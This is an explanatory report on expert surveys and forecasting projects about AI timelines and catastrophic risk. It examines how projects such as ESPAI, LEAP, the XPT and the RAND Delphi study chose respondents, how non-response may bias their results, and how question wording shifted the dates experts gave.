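# Expert elicitation on AI progress and risk: how past surveys and forecasting projects worked, and where they succeeded and failed

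## What expert elicitation is and which projects have applied it to AI

Expert elicitation means asking selected people for numerical judgements, usually probabilities or dates, using a set procedure. Researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence since the 1960s, mostly to estimate when machines will match human ability and, more recently, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A typical answer is "a 50% chance by 2045" or "a 5% chance of human extinction".

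Elicitation in this sense differs from an ordinary opinion poll because events can eventually prove its answers right or wrong. Many questionnaires include both kinds of question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers to forecast when machines would be able to do 39 tasks. It also asked for a preference, namely what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

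### Why ask experts at all

Forecasters trying to predict when human-level machines will arrive have no record of past cases like the mortality tables an actuary uses to estimate how many sixty-year-olds will die next year. They also have no tested theory for deriving a date from today's chips and algorithms.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, found almost no tested methods for forecasting the next fifty years of science, automation, space travel and war, which they were trying to do for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. They argued for going ahead anyway because governments already plan ten to fifty years ahead when they renew cities or buy weapons, so somebody's hunches about the distant future go into those plans whether or not anyone writes them down. They thought it was better to collect the hunches systematically from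 people who know the field, at least until a real predictive theory was available. They also hoped that pressing experts for their reasons might help such a theory get started.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, makes much the same argument six decades later in the project's *FAQ*. A government that rushes a technology, or regulates it, is already relying on guesses about benefits and harms, she says, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than the government's own unacknowledged ones. Grace doesn't claim much more than that, and recommends treating the results as rough estimates that need closer analysis.

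Critics object that people who build AI have no valid technical basis for predicting its future. The argument that planning depends on guesses anyway only partly answers this objection. It gives a reason to state those guesses openly, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, and readers can easily mistake a median of thousands of responses for a measurement.

### From a belief to a curve

Suppose a researcher, answering in 2026, gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. Those are three points on a *cumulative distribution*, a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2090. Subtracting the probability for one year from the probability for a later year gives the chance that the event happens between them. This researcher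 puts 40% on the fifteen years from 2030 to 2045 and another 40% on the forty-five years after that, which leaves 10% for after 2090 or never.

The researcher's three answers don't include a probability for 2035, so any estimate for that year depends on the curve drawn through them. A straight line between the first two points gives about 23%. If we instead assume that the milestone, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving in each new year, a curve with its halfway mark at 2045 gives 28%. That curve passes close to all three answers, with values of 14%, 50% and 90%.

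AI Impacts handles this by fitting a gamma distribution, a flexible family of smooth curves that includes the constant-chance one, to each person's three answers and then averaging everyone's curves. (Combining many answers into one is called *aggregation*.) A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never come. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), 28 of 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from their averages, so their 90% dates describe only the respondents who named a year.

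Researchers often summarize a group's forecasts by taking the year at which each person's curve crosses 50% and ordering those years from earliest to latest. Suppose seven people give 2032, 2038, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2090 and 2200. The *median* is the middle year, 2050. The *quartiles*, here 2038 and 2090, mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the list, and the middle half of the answers lies between them. The average is 2074. If the last person had said 5000 instead, the average would jump to 2474, but the median would still be 2050. Müller and Bostrom's form allowed years as late as 5000, and their average for the 50% date was 41 years later than their median.

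The gap between one person's 10% year and 90% year shows how unsure that person is, while the gap between the quartiles of a panel's answers shows how much its members disagree. The members can all give the same 50% year even if each of them is very uncertain. On Gordon and Helmer's item "reliable weather forecasts", the median 50% year was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. This means a quarter of the panel gave a 50% year before 1972 and a quarter gave one after 1988, not that the panel saw a 50% chance of reliable forecasts arriving between those years.

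### Four ways to run the exercise

The simplest design is the one-off survey, in which each person answers once and alone. The largest series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times among people who published at leading AI venues. It takes about 15 minutes to complete. The sample is large enough for AI Impacts to give different wordings to randomly chosen subsets and test whether the wording changes the answers. The questions are nearly identical across the four rounds, but AI Impacts draws up a new mailing list each time, and in 2023 it expanded the list from two venues to six. Changes in the median between rounds may therefore come partly from different people answering rather than from people changing their minds.

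A Delphi exercise questions the same experts over several rounds and shows them each other's answers anonymously. RAND developed the method to replace meetings, where a persuasive speaker can sway the group and people are reluctant to abandon a view they have stated aloud. Gordon and Helmer ran four rounds about two months apart. In the first, their science panel listed breakthroughs that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the lists to 49 items, and in the second round each expert spread probabilities for every item over a set of time intervals. On ten items the answers were close enough that Gordon and Helmer announced a consensus and invited objections. They picked 17 of the remaining items, reworded some, and sent them back with a summary of the panel's current opinion, asking anyone whose date fell outside the main range to explain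 why. The last round repeated the process and also showed the experts the minority's reasons.

The panel's opinions converged. For chemical control of hereditary defects, the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033 at first and from 1990 to 2010 at the end. But both the panel's membership and the wording of the questions had changed along the way, so Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that sharper questions had narrowed the range. Panelists may also have moved towards the middle to save work, because only outliers had to write down their reasons.

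In a forecasting tournament, participants put probabilities on a long list of questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Earlier tournaments identified *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with experts on particular dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where they debated each other as well as making forecasts. Scoring is much less useful there, because a question about the year 2100 will not resolve in time to reward anyone who took part.

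Finally, organisers can recruit a standing panel and survey it repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of questions, which went out between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The waves just before it were on robotics, the economy, security and AI research. Because LEAP surveys the same people each time, a change in the forecasts is much better evidence that experts have changed their minds than it is in ESPAI. Attrition is the weak point of any panel, because the members still answering in the third year may not resemble the original group.

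*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that doesn't fit any of these designs. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Some were concerned domain experts, and the others were skeptics, mainly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, and looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger question. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Compared with a survey that several thousand people each spend 15 minutes on, this project shows much more about why people hold their views, but very little about how common those views are.

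### The main projects

Some of the early polls are known mainly through Müller and Bostrom's summaries. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled colleagues in about 1972 and included a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover". Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel in 2009, and Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011, handed out paper forms at small conferences. ESPAI's first round followed in 2016. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019, which they published as *Forecasting AI Progress*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports ESPAI's latest results, from the 2024 round.

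| Project | Organiser | Respondents | Number who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 1963–64 | RAND | Experts on six topics, about half of them RAND staff or consultants | 82 | Dates for inventions, including a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests; chance of a major war |
| Michie's poll, about 1972 | Donald Michie | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Years until computers show adult human intelligence; risk of takeover |
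| Conference poll, 2009 | Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | Attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence | 21 | Dates for passing a Turing test, passing a third-grade exam and doing Nobel-level research |
| Conference poll, 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Attendees of the Winter Intelligence conference | 35 | Years by which human-level machine intelligence reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |
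| Four-group poll, 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of conferences on AI theory and on general AI, Greek AI researchers, 100 highly cited authors | 170 | The same three dates for "high-level machine intelligence"; what follows it, good or bad |
| ESPAI 2016 | AI Impacts and collaborators | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | Dates for human-level AI and for single tasks; how good or bad the outcome |
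| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | 296 | Dates for human-level AI and for nearer milestones |
| ESPAI 2022 | AI Impacts | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | As in 2016, plus the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment |
| XPT, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters and domain experts | 169 | Chances of catastrophe and extinction from AI and other causes |
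| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | As in 2022, plus the chance of extinction within 100 years |
| Adversarial collaboration, published 2024 | Forecasting Research Institute | Concerned experts and skeptical forecasters | 22 | Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100; cruxes |
| ESPAI 2024 | AI Impacts | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 | Nearly as in 2023 |
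| LEAP, from 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, superforecasters, US public | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | Regular forecasts of AI's abilities, adoption and effects |

Fewer people answered each question than the totals suggest. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 gave dates for the full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns whole occupations instead of tasks, and each of the 39 individual tasks received only around 250 estimates. AI Impacts deliberately shows each person a random selection of questions so that the survey can include more of them. RAND's 82 experts sat on six separate panels, and a panel returned 14.5 questionnaires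 per round on average, so roughly fifteen people produced the 1964 forecasts about thinking machines.

### Three standards of success

An expert elicitation project can aim to record what experts believe, predict what will happen, or help someone make a decision. It can do well at one of these and badly at the others.

One use of expert elicitation is to record what experts believe. AI Impacts points out that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A survey can show that this is false even if every date and probability in it turns out to be wrong. But the survey would be unreliable if its sample didn't resemble the profession, or if small changes in a question's wording produced different answers.

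Prediction is a harsher test, because experts can report their beliefs faithfully and still be wrong. Forecasts have to be compared with outcomes to see whether they score well and whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. There is little such evidence for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

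Even an accurate forecast may not help decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues observe that they have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because officials who are given a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether a given policy would raise or lower it. A forecast can also be useful because it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. If experts warn of a disaster and a government heads it off in time, any measure of accuracy will count the warning against them, though it was probably the most valuable thing they said. Gordon and Helmer already listed this problem, the self-defeating prophecy, among the objections to their method.

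## Who counted as an expert, and who replied

Researchers who collect forecasts about AI have counted at least four kinds of people as experts: those who attend conferences on general AI, the field's most cited authors, everyone who recently published at a leading venue, and people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. These groups overlap only a little, and their answers differ, so it helps to know whom the organisers invited and who replied when interpreting a claim about what "experts think".

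### Conference audiences and much-cited authors

The 2009 and 2011 polls both surveyed conference audiences. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel collected their forms at a conference in a series that Ben Goertzel had helped to found. Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees of the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford, whose median estimates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

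A conference audience is easy to poll because everyone is in the same building, but someone who thinks general machine intelligence is a fantasy is unlikely to travel to a conference about it. An organiser could get a response from every attendee and still learn very little about the rest of the field.

Müller and Bostrom tried to get around this in 2012 and 2013 by sending the same questions to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on general AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's "every task". They also asked respondents to suppose that such a machine existed and estimate the probability that its long-run effect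 would be an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| General AI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
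| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

People from the general-AI conferences received a fifth of the invitations but supplied 42% of the replies. This largely explains why the pooled median is 2040, which was also their own median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The groups differed much more about danger: people from the general-AI conferences thought catastrophe three times as likely as the most cited authors did. If we weight each group by invitations instead of replies, the pooled probability of catastrophe falls from 18% to about 12%. The lower figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on 26 Greek researchers, but the difference shows how much the result depended on who chose to reply.

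The general-AI group also had the highest response rate of the four, so a high rate does not guarantee a representative sample. It only means that the people who replied resemble the people invited, who in this case were a conference audience.

Citations are a more defensible criterion, but they accumulate over decades, so a ranking drawn up in 2013 favoured people whose main work came before deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress since. With only 29 replies, a few people could move the group's median by years.

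Müller and Bostrom knew that skeptics might not be responding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They therefore picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy group and the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy group expected them somewhat later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are too few to settle much, and they may differ from the 25 who still didn't answer.

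### Everyone who published

To avoid judging who is eminent, AI Impacts selects experts by where they publish. For the 2023 ESPAI, it tried to find an email address for everyone who had published in at least one of six venues the previous year: the leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two conferences that cover AI more broadly (AAAI and IJCAI), and the machine-learning journal JMLR. The search produced about 20,000 names.

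Anyone can check a rule like this, and it leaves the organisers little room to pick people they agree with. But the rule also admits a student who helped with one paper on image compression. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, has complained that the list leaves people out. She calls FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics, the "top AI venues" for that subject. AI Impacts doesn't write to authors there, so even a 100% response rate would not include them.

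AI Impacts sent a pre-announcement, an invitation and many reminders, and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those contacted, compared with 17% the year before. Reminders seem to matter a great deal, since early batches of invitations in 2022 drew response rates of 8% or 9%, about half the final rate.

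Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at one of the two original venues held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. This suggests that expanding from two venues to six did little to distort comparisons with earlier rounds.

AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for a large number of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate. Those who did generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one in ten people on the list were women, so their lower participation can't have changed the overall results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. Those who did expected human-level AI sooner than others and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including a proportionate number of them would have made the results slightly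 more alarming.

This is more than most surveys of AI researchers do. Still, an organiser can find a non-respondent's gender and place of study on a personal web page, but usually not their opinion about extinction.

### The case that worried researchers replied more

The 2023 results made headlines in January 2024 because half the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers, and others raised the response rate in online discussion of the paper. Put together, their argument about non-response runs as follows:

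1. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part.
2. Researchers' opinions about AI risk affected whether they took part.
3. Worried researchers were more likely to take part than unworried ones.
4. The difference was large enough to change the headline result.

Grace and colleagues and their critics agree that 85% of the people invited did not reply, but they disagree about how bad that is. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Critics reply that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and that few large surveys pay participants close to $50.

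The journals are so strict because a low response rate leaves room for a large bias. On a question that all the ESPAI respondents received, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. If everyone who didn't reply would have given less than 5%, the true share among everyone contacted would be 9%. If they would all have given 5% or more, it would be 94%. With a 60% response rate and the same answers, the range would be 35% to 75%. The extremes are very unlikely, and a low response rate isn't evidence that the bias exists. The critics need their other premises to show that it does.

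There is some evidence that opinions affected who took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. He thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to being asked to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of people a link for explaining why they weren't taking part. Only 12 used it, and two of those wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

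Mitchell ignored her invitation for a different reason. She generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that this skews the sample towards junior people, who get less email. It may, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were. Some critics did take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, filled in the survey and later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

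Katja Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to respond, and a handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But she denies that this bias is large.

Critics have also pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to extinction risks. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias. A funder would be more likely to influence the choice of questions than who replied to a vague email.

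### What Grace's reply can and can't rule out

Grace set out her defence in the AI Impacts methodology FAQ in October 2025. She first considers people who started the survey but didn't finish it. If questions about extinction put off unworried researchers, many should quit when they reach them, but in 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question got to the end. She calculates that even if everyone who quit the survey or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the true median would be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

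That answers the worry about dropouts for 2023. The answer is weaker for 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. Dropout rates also cover only people who had already decided to take part. Grace argues that if few people leave on seeing the risk questions, few are likely to have declined the survey because they expected such questions. This is reasonable, but someone who has started a 15-minute survey for $50 has more reason to put up with an irritating question than someone who hasn't yet opened the email.

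Grace partly answers this too. Most recipients couldn't have known the survey would ask about risk, because the invitation didn't mention it. About 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some recipients could have recognised AI Impacts or its affiliations, but in 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and saw no consistent effect on the response rate, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

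Her best evidence comes from people with no special interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% reported as much thought as one would expect from a professional AI safety researcher. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So committed activists can't be the source of the 5% figure.

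Looking only at respondents who had thought little about extinction from AI doesn't remove the bias, because they also chose to reply. Researchers who have barely considered the idea can still have an opinion about it, and some find it vaguely plausible while others find it silly. If those who find it silly are more likely to delete an email about "the future of AI progress", then those who reply are a skewed sample of the researchers who have thought little about it.

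AI Impacts got a 15% response rate, and 58% of the replies gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If exactly half of all the researchers on the list would have given that answer, response rates of 17.4% in that half and 12.6% in the other would produce these figures. If a wider gap in response rates produced the same figures, the true median would be below 5%.

A gap between response rates of 17.4% and 12.6% is smaller than the "massive bias" that Grace argues against. The less responsive half in this example replies at 84% of the overall rate, the same shortfall that AI Impacts measured among people who studied in Asia. So we can't conclude from the survey that the profession's median is 5% rather than, say, 3%.

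The broader finding, that at least a substantial minority of AI researchers take the danger seriously, is much more reliable. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. For the true share to be only 20%, people with that view would have to be about two and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else. None of the differences that Grace reports comes close to that, and it would be surprising if such a vague invitation produced one that large.

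Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring whether their answers differ. One critic proposed inviting 4,000 randomly chosen authors and offering each $100. If 30% accepted, the payments would total $120,000, close to the roughly $100,000 that Grace mentions spending on respondents. Nobody knows whether $100 would get 30% of researchers to reply. But 1,200 answers at a 30% response rate would be better evidence about the profession than 2,778 at 15%, because sampling error is small at either size and non-response is the main problem.

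### Larger lists and self-selected audiences

A survey published in 2025 by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London gathered answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, about 50% more respondents than ESPAI had in 2023. According to AI Impacts, its response rate was 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. Anyone who rejects ESPAI because only 15% replied therefore has more reason to reject this survey. Grace, who runs ESPAI and so isn't a neutral judge, also notes that O'Donovan's team chose the survey population themselves without making the selection transparent, apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and don't report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

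People often contrast the two surveys on extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The London team had asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and valued the answers as a record of how researchers currently see risk, not as predictions.

This conflicts with ESPAI less than it seems to, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on human extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. In ESPAI itself, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, a larger share than for any other scenario on the survey's list. The two groups of researchers may hold similar opinions but have answered different questions.

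O'Donovan's survey shows that "AI researchers" can be too broad a category. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of respondents working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need explicit permission from creators. The result of a survey on a question like this depends partly on how many respondents work for companies that want the data.

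Some surveys question people who have come to an event, rather than emailing a list of 100,000. One at Harvard in 2026 gave a median risk near 50%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The audience was self-selected, as the general-AI audiences were in 2009 and 2012. Interest in the subject can't explain the whole gap, because ESPAI respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of other respondents. An audience like Harvard's probably differs from publishing researchers in other ways too, including how its members became interested. The Harvard result describes the people who attended, and treating it as a newer measurement of what ESPAI measures would suggest a tenfold rise in researchers' estimates that may never have happened.

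The same caution applies to a survey reported in the press on 7 November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress.

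Opinion may well have moved in three years, given how fast AI has, but the difference of fifteen points or more is not a reliable measure of that change. AI Impacts had asked which speed would make people feel optimistic, which is milder than favouring a slowdown, and it offered no option to stop. The comparison also requires the two samples to be alike. A majority would be striking if the respondents were authors drawn from a complete list who didn't know the topic beforehand, but nearly certain if they had answered a call about catastrophic risk. "More than half of those questioned" fits either case, so the figure can't yet be used to estimate what the profession wants.

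### Hand-picked panels and people with a track record

Some organisers choose people they have reason to trust, rather than trying to represent a profession. The clearest example is the superforecaster. The label comes from a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015, where the organisers gave it to roughly the top 2% of participants each year. Of the four meanings of "expert", this is the only one based on a record of correct predictions, although those predictions were mostly about elections, wars and prices over the following months.

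The choice of who counts as an expert greatly affects the answers. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A project that averaged the two groups' forecasts could get almost any figure in between by changing how many of each it recruited.

LEAP has both kinds of people and reports them separately. The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts by field and standing. At launch there were 339: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and about a quarter of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

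This mix suits LEAP because many of its questions are about adoption, electricity use and jobs, on which an economist may know more than someone who designs neural networks. But "the median LEAP expert" doesn't represent any real population. Policy specialists make up 35% of the panel and computer scientists 22% because the Institute recruited them in those proportions, and a different mix could give a different median.

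The choice of panel members matters more when experts disagree more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts to uncertainty within each person's answers and the other half to disagreement between people, so the choice of members could substantially affect the result.

The same paper notes that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. Those executives know things about unreleased systems that most professors don't, but they also have a reason to impress investors, and they weren't selected by a rule. LEAP includes some of their employees, but a few dozen people from industry can't move the median of 339 much. A reader who thinks the companies know best will therefore learn more from the industry members' answers alone than from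 the panel's median.

Taking part in LEAP also takes much more time than answering ESPAI, because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys LEAP's members every month. People willing to spend that much time on forecasts about AI probably find the subject more important, or more enjoyable, than colleagues who decline the invitation. Surveying the same people repeatedly can't correct for who agreed to join.

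## How the wording of timeline questions changed the answers

Organisers of a timeline survey have to define the event they are asking experts to date. "Human-level AI" is too vague for a questionnaire, since a machine could draft contracts better than most lawyers and still be unable to fix a sink, so each project has written its own definition. The dates experts give depend heavily on the wording, including parts that logically shouldn't matter.

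### What counts as human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom didn't want their definition to put anyone off, so they avoided "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which people associate with particular groups and opinions. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later decided that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could replace drivers, cleaners and shop assistants would do the jobs of many working people while covering only a few of the professions on a list.

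Grace and colleagues reused the name in ESPAI for a much higher bar, which is met when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Their question about the full automation of labor (FAOL) comes with the same two instructions. An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that is true of every occupation.

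Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used an even less demanding milestone in their 2019 survey. They asked when machines would collectively be able to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of the tasks that matter to the economy, without any condition on cost.

For LEAP's eighth wave in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that customers can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labor it replaces. A footnote in the institute's post describes the event as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different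 and apparently harder standard.

| Question | Work covered | Whom machines must match or beat | Cost limit | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | None | 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | None | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | 2047 |
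| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | 2116 |
| LEAP 2026, AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Machines that met ESPAI's definition of HLMI would also meet the first two definitions in the table, because if they beat human workers at every task they also beat the typical worker at most of them. A consistent forecaster therefore can't expect ESPAI's HLMI earlier than the other two. The median answer was 2040 among Müller and Bostrom's respondents and 2061 among ESPAI's first respondents, in 2016. The later date might reflect ESPAI's stricter definition, growing pessimism among researchers between the surveys, or the large share of general-AI enthusiasts in Müller and Bostrom's sample, and we can't tell which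 from the two medians alone.

LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI's in that it leaves out plumbing and surgery and allows the system to be expensive. It is harder to meet in that the system must be on sale, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

LEAP's date also comes from a two-part question. The Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050. Someone who gave both median answers would put only a 40% chance (half of 80%) on the panel agreeing by 2050. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the probability in the second part reached 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. In that part, experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two reaches 62.5% in about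 2057. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their date needs the same correction.

The other 20% covers three different outcomes: AGI arrives after 2100, it never arrives, or it arrives but most of the panel does not call it AGI. A reader has disputed a short summary of a LEAP forecast before. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, and the reader, who had checked the full report, objected that this might well misreport the answers.

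Definitions matter just as much when the same people answer all the questions. The 21 people whom Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled in 2009 gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a third-grade exam by 2030, pass a Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2006, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research included multiple-choice questions for the audience. Asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", 41% answered "never" and 19% chose a date within 50 years. Asked when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, 14% answered "never" and 46% chose a date within 50 years. People can hold both views if they think "every aspect" includes more than thought. But a reporter could have cited either 41% or 14% as the share of AI researchers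 who considered human-level AI impossible.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in three ways to reduce the influence of any one framing. One was the direct question about HLMI, and another was the question about all occupations. The third, which came from the economist Robin Hanson, was indirect. Respondents estimated how long their subfield had taken to reach its current state and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered. Someone who thinks that twenty years of work have covered a tenth of the distance implies another 180 years at the same pace, perhaps without meaning to make that forecast.

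The two direct questions produced very different dates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found an aggregate 50% date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The 10% dates were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. Each question went to a different, randomly chosen group, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent gave inconsistent answers, but random groups of this size should hold similar views on average. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years between the 50% dates.

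Respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a gap that on its face is impossible to justify. Every job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. FAOL therefore can't come later than HLMI. If anything, it should come slightly earlier, because it only requires that someone could build the machines.

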